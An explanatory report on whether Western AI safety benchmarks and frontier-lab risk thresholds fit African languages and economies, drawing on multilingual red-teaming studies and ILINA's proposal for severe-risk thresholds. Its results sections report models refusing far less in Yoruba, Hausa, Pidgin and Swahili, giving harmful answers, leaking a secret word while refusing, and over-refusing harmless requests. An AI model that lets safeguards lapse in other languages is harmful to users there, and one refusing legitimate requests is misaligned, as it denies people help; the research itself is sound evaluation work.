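# African researchers and communities on whether Western AI safety evaluations fit African contexts

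## How AI safety is tested, and who in Africa questions the tests

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can or will do something harmful. Developers run these tests before they release a model, governments run them through public safety institutes, and buyers and regulators consult the results. Most of the widely used tests come from the United States and the United Kingdom. Their designers usually work in English and decide what to look for by drawing up a harm taxonomy, a list of the harm categories that a test covers. Some African researchers doubt that one can learn much from the results about how a model will behave in Lagos or Nairobi, or that the taxonomies include the harms that matter most there.

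### What the tests measure

The most familiar kind of safety evaluation is the harmful-request benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Here the items are requests that a chatbot should decline or handle with care. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) uses the stock example, "How do I make a bomb?", to explain the AILuminate benchmark. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and universities, and is worth examining closely because its makers are unusually frank about its limits.

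For the first version, contractors supplied 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half kept secret. Each half has 1,000 prompts per harm category. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safeguards and offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. The tester sends each prompt to the chatbot once, with no follow-up. A panel of language models then marks each answer as violating or nonviolating, and people check a small share of the marks.

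MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that a chatbot's final grade depends on how its share of violating answers compares with that of some of the safest small open models. If those reference models gave violating answers to 2% of the prompts, a chatbot that did so for between 1% and 3% would earn "Good", and one above 6% would earn "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, at under 0.1%. MLCommons concedes that a chatbot that refused every request would pass easily, because the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness.

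The harm taxonomy has 12 categories in three groups:

| Group | Harm categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual (harmful in some uses only) | Specialized advice on elections, finance, health or law; sexual content |

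The definition of "specialized advice" lets an answer about medicine or voting pass if it carries a disclaimer, and human markers are told not to judge whether the answer is true. A chatbot could get the dose of a malaria drug wrong, recommend seeing a doctor, and pass. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the first version doesn't cover bias or inaccurate medical advice.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model would enable a determined person to do, regardless of how polite its answers are. For example, to find out whether a model helps novices plan work with a dangerous virus, evaluators could give one group the model and a search engine, give a similar group only the search engine, and have biologists grade both sets of plans. The difference between the groups' grades is the "uplift". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, recommends this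 approach in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for serious cyberattacks. The Forum stresses that uplift depends on the baseline, meaning the expertise, time and tools a person would have had anyway, and that local conditions can change the result. Where a country barely controls access to biological materials, advice that looks harmless elsewhere may substantially help an attacker. This is a notable concession from a developers' body, since public tests for these dangers are mostly in English.

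The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, keep their own short lists of such dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered CBRN weapons and automated AI research. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for outside review. Each company also decides how much damage makes a risk severe, and the ILINA Program in Kenya disputes where that line should fall.

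### English first, other languages later

Ghosh and colleagues report that a global, multilingual team wrote AILuminate's prompts and marking guidelines in American English and in line with US cultural norms, without a public comment period. They call the standard generic and "in no way regionalized". They also list known ways for a benchmark to go wrong, including prompt writers favouring the topics and phrasing of their own demographic group. MLCommons did not adopt one possible remedy, which was to record who the writers were and recruit more from under-sampled groups.

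Since then, the benchmark has gained French and some Chinese. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese were next. No African language is on either list. French is an official language across much of West and Central Africa, but MLCommons specified the French spoken in France.

MLCommons no longer defends a single standard for everyone. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (MLCommons, 2026) gives the example of a user who wonders whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. The Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for seeing someone off at a funeral, so a good answer includes a warning, which a translated American test would never check for. Regional partners now decide what counts as an appropriate answer in their own cultures. By March 2026 they had produced more than 7,000 text-and-image prompts from four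 places, and the goal is to cover at least six regions, all in East and South Asia. The 12 harm categories are also being adapted for each region, according to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*.

The consortium has accepted much of the critics' argument for Asia, but not for Africa. One reason may be its choice of partners. They include Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, South Korea's AI safety institute and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the new languages closely match the partners' countries. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names more than 80 organisations in the working group behind the benchmark, and the only African university among them is Mohamed First University in Oujda, Morocco. There is also a technical obstacle, because language models, including those that would have to act as judges, cover many African languages poorly, as Ghosh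 and colleagues note. In 2025 MLCommons was working with Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, on a study of which African languages were ready for a benchmark.

Governments have gone a little further. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a joint test in ten languages, including Swahili, and Kenya took part. In February 2026, developers also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to evaluate their models in more languages, although Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* notes that these are not binding.

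### A survey of 37 benchmarks

AILuminate might be an outlier. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*) provides the best check on that. It reviews 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 concern safety and ten test general ability, such as answering questions, for comparison. One author scored every benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine dimensions, and the other re-scored 12 of them without seeing the first scores.

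They conclude that translation from English is the dominant way of producing test data. Only two of the 37 datasets consist entirely of translations, while eight consist of native-language material, two are synthetic, and 25 mix their sources, so the conclusion rests on what went into the mixed datasets. Machine translation from English-annotated sources supplied 77% of the data in PolyGuard, a very large multilingual collection for training safety filters. English made up 81.4% of the seed data for DuoGuard, whose developers claim support for 29 languages. The general finding looks more reliable than the exact split, because the two raters agreed poorly about how native each dataset was. Their agreement score was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.43 overall, and they tightened the definitions afterwards.

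Translated safety datasets tend to keep the original list of harms. PolyGuard applied the MLCommons taxonomy to 17 languages without checking whether it suited the cultures concerned. CultureGuard replaced American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar identity numbers but kept the Western harm categories. Bad translation can be corrected. LinguaSafe cut the error rate in its Bengali prompts from 71% to 12% through rounds of machine and human correction, but its harm categories also stayed Western.

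Coverage of dialect and code-switching (mixing languages within a conversation or sentence) had the lowest average score, 0.44 out of 2. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks scored zero on it. Locally derived harm categories averaged 0.81. Mustafa and Wu also found that only five benchmarks systematically measured over-refusal, where a model or filter blocks harmless requests. This omission could matter a great deal in languages that filters barely cover. One study in their review found that a type of filter that treats unfamiliar text as suspicious blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali.

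Mustafa and Wu do not count benchmarks for Africa separately, but they can be counted from their list. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks and nine of the 10 ability benchmarks mainly target low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets. Only one safety benchmark, AfriHate, is specifically for African languages, with about 75,000 items in 15 of them. Three ability benchmarks are also specifically for African languages (IrokoBench, AfriQA and AfroBench), and AfroBench covers 64 languages. Some broader safety tests include an African language; S-Eval, for example, includes Swahili. About two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, came from Egypt.

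Even the count of one is too high, because AfriHate is a collection of hateful and abusive language for building and testing detectors. It cannot show whether a chatbot would refuse a dangerous request in Hausa. The survey, which describes the field as of late 2025, lists no benchmark of harmful requests designed for African languages.

A shortage of money and institutional support seems a more likely reason than a lack of skill, since African researchers had already built large benchmarks of AI ability. AfriHate required more than 20 institutions and a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in neglected regions, yet it still has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some languages.

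The gap narrowed when the GSMA (the mobile operators' trade association) and the data-science platform Zindi released a new set of safety tests, which tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* dates to July 2026. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes how 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. The organisers removed near-duplicates, had language models grade the rest, partly for cultural specificity, and kept 4,216. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba account for 69% of these. The largest categories include illegal activity, misinformation, cybersecurity and unsafe medical advice, so the list overlaps heavily with the standard ones while adding to them. The organisers kept only attacks that worked repeatedly, so the collection is good evidence of where models fail, but it cannot show how often they would fail in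 ordinary use.

### The African participants

Masakhane is a grassroots network whose members build language technology for African languages. Its community produced AfriHate and the three African ability benchmarks. Lelapa AI, a company in Johannesburg, develops language models and speech tools for the same languages.

The ILINA Program is an AI governance organisation in Kenya, and its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studies what countries in the global south can do about global catastrophic risks, according to LawAI's profile *Cecil Abungu*. The program also runs seminars and fellowships for young African researchers.

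In South Africa, the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that also produces an international index of responsible AI. The hub offers university courses and plans workshops in red-teaming, the practice of provoking a model into harmful output to find its weaknesses. It focuses particularly on harms against women and girls, such as synthetic content and disinformation. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign office fund the hub. Britain therefore helps to fund criticism of the standard tests, some of which its own AI Security Institute designs and runs. Research ICT Africa, also in Cape Town, is a think tank on digital policy.

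The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. The Union does not test models itself, but critics can use its strategy as an official African statement of priorities to compare with the Western lists.

These circles overlap. Gathoni Ireri, for example, works for both ILINA and the Cape Town initiative, as Tech Policy Press' profile *Gathoni Ireri* records. Shared staff do not guarantee shared views, though, and the critics make three distinct objections:

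- Tests in English miss failures that appear when people use models in African languages.
- Developers set the bar for severe harm too high for small economies and overlook how weak infrastructure makes damage worse.
- The standard harm lists leave out the harms that Africans meet most often.

Several authors raise more than one of these objections. Chinasa Okolo (2025) argues in *A new writing series*, an essay for the Brookings Institution in Washington, that benchmarks neglect African languages and that the field neglects present-day harms. The objections can also conflict. Okolo thinks debates about AI safety have given too much attention to speculative catastrophes, whereas ILINA takes catastrophe seriously and wants a definition that would include one in Africa.

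## Whether English safety tests predict behaviour in African languages

An English test can predict how a model will behave in Hausa only if the model understands Hausa about as well as English and declines the same requests in both. African language researchers have good evidence that models often fail both conditions. The failures are uneven, though, and a lower refusal rate (the share of harmful requests a model declines) doesn't always mean the model did more harm.

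### How well models know the languages

Language models learn from text, and most African languages have little of it online. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report in *AfriGuard* that one large web collection contains about 2,400 megabytes of text in Swahili, 239 in Yoruba and five in Wolof.

In 2024, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to test its models in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and the models' ability clearly varied by language. On one test, GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English, 58.5 in Hausa and 42.7 in Amharic. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.1 in Swahili but only 6.1 in Amharic. These tests measured skills such as reading and reasoning, not whether the models would refuse a harmful request.

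The Masakhane community had been documenting the same gap. *IrokoBench* (2024) compared models' scores in English with their scores in African languages. *AfroBench* (2023), which now includes models from 2025, combines 22 datasets and 15 tasks. All the general-purpose models it tested did worse than models trained for the particular task, and much worse than they did in English, although the gap was smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4o. Lelapa AI instead trained its own small model, InkubaLM, for five African languages.

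Masakhane relies on native speakers to make and check its data. For AfriGuard, a safety dataset from Masakhane members and others, Azime and colleagues instead had Grok 3, a language model, generate the scenarios and requests in English, partly because other models refused sensitive topics. They then ran the text through Google Translate. Each of the ten languages had a coordinator and three paid annotators, all living in the country concerned and most with a background in linguistics or translation. The annotators rated whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic, labelled the requests as safe or unsafe, and corrected the translations. They approved nearly everything except in Wolof, where they found about 15% of the scenarios implausible.

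### Why a refusal learned in English might not carry over

Developers mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to produce language. People rate its answers to such requests, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely. The raters and examples overwhelmingly use English. Faruna (2026) argues in *LSR* that models therefore learn to associate refusal with English wording, and may not refuse the same request in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. He infers this from models' answers and did not examine their internal workings.

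Earlier results fit his explanation. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages such as Zulu. A year later, another team found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

Writing systems may matter too. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and they split Amharic's Ge'ez script far less efficiently than the Latin alphabet. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect that this is why models often misunderstand requests in Amharic, even though it is better resourced than several languages that they handle more easily.

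Poor comprehension also makes test results hard to interpret. A model that barely understands Yoruba may repeat the question or produce nonsense. It would then look unsafe to testers who count refusals but safe to those who count harmful answers, because it gave neither. Neither count shows how the model would behave if it understood the question.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Researchers at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) in Cameroon and their collaborators addressed this by measuring comprehension separately. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 harmful requests, adapting 172 from existing English datasets and writing 228 about Nigerian situations. The requests are divided equally among hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes.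 A Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations, while a Pidgin speaker translated the requests from scratch into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English.

The team sent every request once to each of six models. Two native speakers per language independently judged 30% of the answers, deciding whether each was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the request. A third person settled disagreements. The table gives the results as percentages of requests, in the order English / Yoruba / Pidgin.

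| Model | Refused | Harmful answer | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |

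Qwen3's rate of harmful answers in Yoruba is misleading on its own. At 1%, it is the lowest in the table, but the model understood only 8% of the requests. In Pidgin, it understood 87% of requests and gave harmful answers to 28%, about twice its English rate. Aya 101's developers trained it on 101 languages, including Yoruba, but it understood little Yoruba and was the most harmful model in English.

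The Pidgin results support Anyanwu and colleagues' conclusion that harmful answers became more common for most models in the Nigerian languages, but the Yoruba results do not. In Pidgin, the rate rose for four of the six models. In Yoruba, it rose for two and fell for four, and the average across the models dropped from 26% to 19%. GPT-4o mini is a better example of their other conclusion, that English-based scores can overstate safety. It almost stopped refusing in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers rose by 23 percentage points. With about 120 scored answers per model and language, chance could shift any one rate by up to nine points, so it is unlikely to explain a rise that large.

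The comprehension scores are less trustworthy. GPT-4o mini scored higher in Yoruba than in English, which is hard to believe. Its English score of 50% is close to the 53% of requests it didn't refuse, so the annotators may have counted some refusals as failures to understand. It's also odd that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to more Yoruba requests than it was scored as understanding.

Pidgin offers a cleaner test of whether refusals carry over from English, because most of the models could follow it reasonably well. Across the six models, the refusal rate for harmful instructions was 52% and the harmful-answer rate was 27% in both languages. For cultural stereotypes, harmful answers rose from 26% in English to 44% in Pidgin, although comprehension barely fell. An English test would therefore have predicted the models' behaviour in Pidgin well for harmful instructions but badly for cultural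 stereotypes.

### The test by government institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that more carried over from English in a larger exercise, the joint test in which Kenya took part. Singapore's institute tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The partners translated over 6,000 prompts, many of them from AILuminate, covering privacy, violent crime, nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

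The English scores alone would have given a fair idea of the overall results, since every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of English. The average share of acceptable responses was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, though the institutes do not disclose which was which. Safeguards lagged in Mandarin and Japanese as well as Swahili, and English did worse than some other languages on privacy.

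However, the averages hid serious weaknesses. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. The models' scores in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. Some of the unacceptable Swahili answers may have been confused rather than dangerous, since an irrelevant answer could count as unacceptable.

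Kenya's chapter on Swahili reports that the models mixed Swahili with English, answered a different question or repeated the prompt word for word. They also partly complied before refusing. In one answer, a model declined to reveal a secret word and disclosed it anyway. In some cases the models clearly refused a prompt in English but produced some of the harmful content before refusing the same prompt in Swahili. The chapter doesn't report how often any of this happened.

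An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, also failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't..."). But overall, the judge disagreed with people less in Swahili than in Japanese, Telugu or French. Swahili is probably close to a best case among African languages because so much text is available in it, so good results in Swahili would be weak evidence about Wolof or Igala.

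Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. Each language had a single test run and few annotators, and one of the two models officially supported only English.

### A steep drop in West African languages

The most dramatic figures come from LSR, Faruna's benchmark for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. He tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and reports that it refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55% in the other languages. To express the loss, he defines a measure called refusal centroid drift:

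drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

A drift of 0 means the model refuses as often as it does in English, and a drift of 1 means it never refuses. Drift for Yoruba should be 1 − 0.55 ÷ 0.90, or 0.39, but Faruna reports 0.35, which is 0.90 minus 0.55. The figures for all four languages contain the same error.

| Language | Refusal rate | Drift by the formula | Drift as printed |
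|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The error makes the losses look smaller than they are by Faruna's own definition, but it is easy to fix. The small sample is a more serious problem. The test has only 14 requests per language, so one answer changes a rate by about seven percentage points. The gap between Yoruba, the best of the four languages, and Igala, the worst, is about three answers, which is too small to support his claim that refusals weaken as training data becomes scarcer.

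The comparison also changes both the language and the framing of the requests. The English requests are blunt, while those in the African languages place the same intent in culturally familiar settings. Faruna sensibly wanted requests that a native speaker might really make, but this leaves no way to tell how much of the drop comes from the language and how much from the framing. He says the model refuses culturally framed requests in English at high rates too, but gives no figures.

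Faruna's scoring probably exaggerates the drop in refusals further. The program that sorts the answers looks for English phrases such as "I can't" and "unable to provide", so a polite refusal in Yoruba would count as compliance. It also counts very short answers as refusals, which would make the drop look smaller. Faruna acknowledges both problems.

In AIMS, human annotators confirmed that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a close relative of Faruna's model, refused 55% of requests in Yoruba, the same rate as in LSR. Yet its harmful answers fell from 13% in English to 6% in Yoruba. AIMS used different requests, so it isn't a direct check on LSR. But it shows that fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers, so LSR is best seen as a reason to run a larger test.

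### What changes with newer models

All the models in these three tests are old by late 2026 standards. TukaBench covers newer models in seven African languages. Akinode and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which are neither. The figures below are percentages of harmful requests, first for English and then averaged across six African languages.

| Model | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected |
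|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 5.8 / 9.3 | 3.5 / 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 / 79.9 | 10.9 / 7.5 | 8.4 / 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 / 43.4 | 13.9 / 32.6 | 5.0 / 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 / 53.6 | 2.1 / 2.4 | 21.9 / 44.0 |
| Average of 16 models | 78.1 / 62.7 | 15.8 / 17.2 | 6.1 / 20.1 |

On average, the models refused far less often in African languages than in English, but deflections replaced nearly all of the missing refusals. English results predicted behaviour in African languages well for Claude Opus 4.8 but very poorly for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

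A model may deflect a request because it did not understand it or to avoid answering it. Akinode and colleagues treat deflection mainly as a sign of misunderstanding, but that can't explain every case, because Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the requests in English, which it is unlikely to have trouble understanding. Harmless requests give better evidence of misunderstanding, since a model has less reason to avoid them. Claude Opus 4.8 went off target on 16% of harmless requests in English and on an average of 28% in six African languages.

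TukaBench also separates the effect of language from that of local content, which LSR could not do. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of standard requests in English and about 3% of them in translation. When the team reset the same requests in African places and institutions, the rates were 7% in English and 11% in African languages. For this model, the African setting made more difference than the language, so an English-only test with African settings could catch part of what standard tests miss.

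Better comprehension will not necessarily make models safer. On one set of Amharic requests, deflections fell from about 50% for Grok 3 to 27% for its successor Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%, because Grok 3's failure to understand some requests had prevented it from answering them harmfully. Code-switching between English and an African language also reduced deflections, but harmful answers became slightly rarer on average for all six models tested.

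These figures depend on an LLM judge, GPT-4.1. Native speakers re-scored 1,500 answers from five of the models and agreed with the judge only 65% of the time, with agreement ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. They also found much more harm, rating 26% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful, against 9% in the judge's scoring of the full set. The native speakers worked from a sample of 50 requests, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference that large suggests that the judge missed many harmful answers. No one re-scored the English answers in the same way, so the finding that harmful answers barely increase outside English is less secure than it looks in the table.

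The most recent results come from AfriGuard, where GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 for handling risk in English and 96.7 in African languages. Gemini 3.6 Flash dropped from 87.8 to 82.7, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, from 87.5 to 68.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and ageing model, fell from 76.0 to 32.2. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same model family as the top scorer and might have favoured it. Still, the gap between English and African languages looks small for the best commercial models and large for the open ones that a clinic or start-up with little money might run.

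Even the leading model wrote worse in African languages, with its linguistic quality score falling from 99.0 to 86.2. Azime and colleagues found that many answers from weaker models failed to help a wrongdoer only because they were garbled or incomplete. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that tests that ignore language quality can wrongly count it as refusal.

A deployer can add a guardian model, a separate model that checks conversations and flags unsafe content, but many of these are unreliable in African languages. Nearly half of those that Azime and colleagues tested in these languages scored 53 or less out of 100 at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, which is close to guessing because the dataset contains about equal numbers of each. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly let harmful requests through, while most of the others blocked harmless ones. Some stronger models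 also block harmless requests. When the team tried Claude Fable 5 as a judge, it rejected 3% of the harmless items in English and 11% in African languages.

Training on African data can narrow the gap, even in a small model. Azime and colleagues used their data to train a guardian model with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and it performed competitively with one more than 30 times its size. Ordinary chat models also improved, though less predictably. Training on example answers raised Tiny Aya Earth's score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. The same training made another small model, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, much better at separating safe from unsafe requests in English, but worse at naming the type of harm.

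## The ILINA Program's case for redefining severe risk

A model that handles Swahili as well as English could still do more damage in Kenya than in Britain, because Kenya's hospitals, power grid and treasury have less in reserve when something goes wrong. The ILINA Program bases its case for redefining severe risk on this difference. Its researchers accept Western developers' focus on catastrophe, but they want developers to measure a catastrophe against the size of the country it strikes and to trace how local conditions would lead to it.

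### The earlier argument

ILINA researchers first had to argue that severe AI risk concerned Africa. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, asked what countries in the Global South could add to the governance of global catastrophic risks. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, gave those countries reasons to worry. It defined "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which the researchers expected within five to ten years.

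The ILINA Program lists six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation on a new scale, cultural subordination, and AI that does not act on human values, which at worst could end in human extinction. The first five build on weaknesses that many of these countries already have. For example, poorer countries have often grown by selling cheap labour, and if AI makes that labour unnecessary, foreign companies may take the work home and automate it. Conflict is already frequent, with about 31 conflicts involving states in Africa in 2020, and AI could make it more destructive. These are all forecasts, and much in them depends on how cheap and widely available the technology becomes.

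In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) move from reasons for concern to the design of tests. They start from the portability gap, the difference between the conditions in which evaluators test a system and those in which people use it. Their framework covers less than the 2024 list because it includes only harm that arrives quickly, which would exclude gradual economic decline and cultural subordination. Chinasa Okolo is a co-author, despite her doubts about speculative catastrophes.

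### How large a loss counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues call a risk severe if a frontier model could cause the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP.

To set the threshold for deaths, Ireri and colleagues looked at recent African massacres and political crises. In 2020, attackers killed hundreds of civilians in Axum, Ethiopia, in about 24 hours. Boko Haram killed somewhere between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days. Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 post-election crisis killed at least 3,000 over five months. Because some of these killings happened so quickly, the researchers also count hundreds of deaths within weeks, but they drop this from their final recommended definition. Burundi's 2015 crisis, another of their reference cases, killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year and would probably meet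 neither standard.

The table compares their thresholds with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the original Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) released that September. It also includes the thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Ireri and colleagues describe them.

| Source | People killed or gravely injured | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands (deaths only) | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
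| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of a country's GDP |

ILINA's threshold for deaths is close to the companies', while both state laws would cover disasters with far fewer deaths. ILINA differs mainly on financial losses. Ireri and colleagues give the example of a $200 billion loss, which Britain could survive and Kenya could not. Kenya holds about $10 billion in foreign reserves and Britain about $175 billion, so in their example Britain spends its reserves and borrows the remaining $25 billion. This accounting is crude because owners and insurers would bear much of such a loss, but a better calculation would still show the difference in scale.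 The next table uses their figures to calculate the loss as a share of each country's GDP.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% | 0.03% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154% | 0.8% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | over 24,000% | 122% |

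Five percent of Britain's GDP is nearly the same sum as the companies' "hundreds of billions", so the proposal would give Kenya roughly the standard Britain already has.

California's threshold weakens the objection considerably. A $1 billion loss is under 1% of Kenya's GDP, so a disaster there would meet California's threshold well before ILINA's. The two thresholds are equal for a country with a GDP of $20 billion. ILINA's is lower for smaller economies, which include Rwanda's and many others in Africa. In São Tomé and Príncipe, $1 billion is more than the country produces in a year. California also counts only property damage or loss, whereas Ireri and colleagues count economic losses in general. A long failure of a payments network might therefore meet their definition but not California's.

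A purely relative rule also has a flaw. In the United States, where GDP is around $30 trillion, a 5% threshold would be about $1.5 trillion, so a developer who applied it there could overlook losses that exceed the companies' current thresholds. Using whichever of the two thresholds is lower would solve this. Ireri and colleagues don't suggest it, though it fits their purpose. They also concede that the precise level is debatable. They chose 5% as a loss from which a country would probably recover, but they don't test it against countries that have suffered losses of that size.

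### What the companies' documents now contain

The companies have changed their wording since the versions that Ireri and colleagues cite. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since, so the 2023 figures are no longer good evidence of its threshold for severe risk. Google DeepMind defines severe risk by what a model can do, and Ireri and colleagues cite no damage figure for it.

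OpenAI has two definitions of severe risk. The Preparedness Framework keeps the higher threshold because, OpenAI explains, the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size, while other safeguards deal with lesser harms. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. That framework may change, because the company was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

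The two OpenAI documents also show roughly what lowering the threshold would change. Their damage thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred, yet they cover much the same dangers. The main addition in the newer one is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can often handle better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. OpenAI was following legislation, so the comparison is limited evidence. Still, it suggests that a developer could adopt ILINA's 5% and keep running the same tests, though the part of the framework that deals with how harm comes about would require more work.

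### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Ireri and colleagues divide a risk into three parts. The hazard is the source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness that lets the danger do harm, and the exposure is where and how widely the hazard and the vulnerability meet.

Ireri and colleagues use malaria as their example. From 1955 the World Health Organization ran a global campaign to eradicate the disease, largely by sustained spraying, and changed the method little from place to place. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where malaria was still the fourth-largest cause of death in 2021. Ireri and colleagues argue that the hazard was the same everywhere, but that Africa was vulnerable because its weak health services could not treat existing cases while money went to eradication. They define its exposure as the large area where malaria and weak services coincided.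 The history is a good warning against exporting a method that worked elsewhere, but it illustrates hazard, vulnerability and exposure less clearly. The malaria historians they quote also blame the "very limited variety of epidemiological situations" in the early trials, which suggests that the disease itself behaved differently in tropical Africa.

For AI, the evidence concerns vulnerability:

- Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity.
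- The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage.
- Fewer than half of Africans have a power supply that works all or most of the time.
- African countries produce only about 1% of the world's health data.

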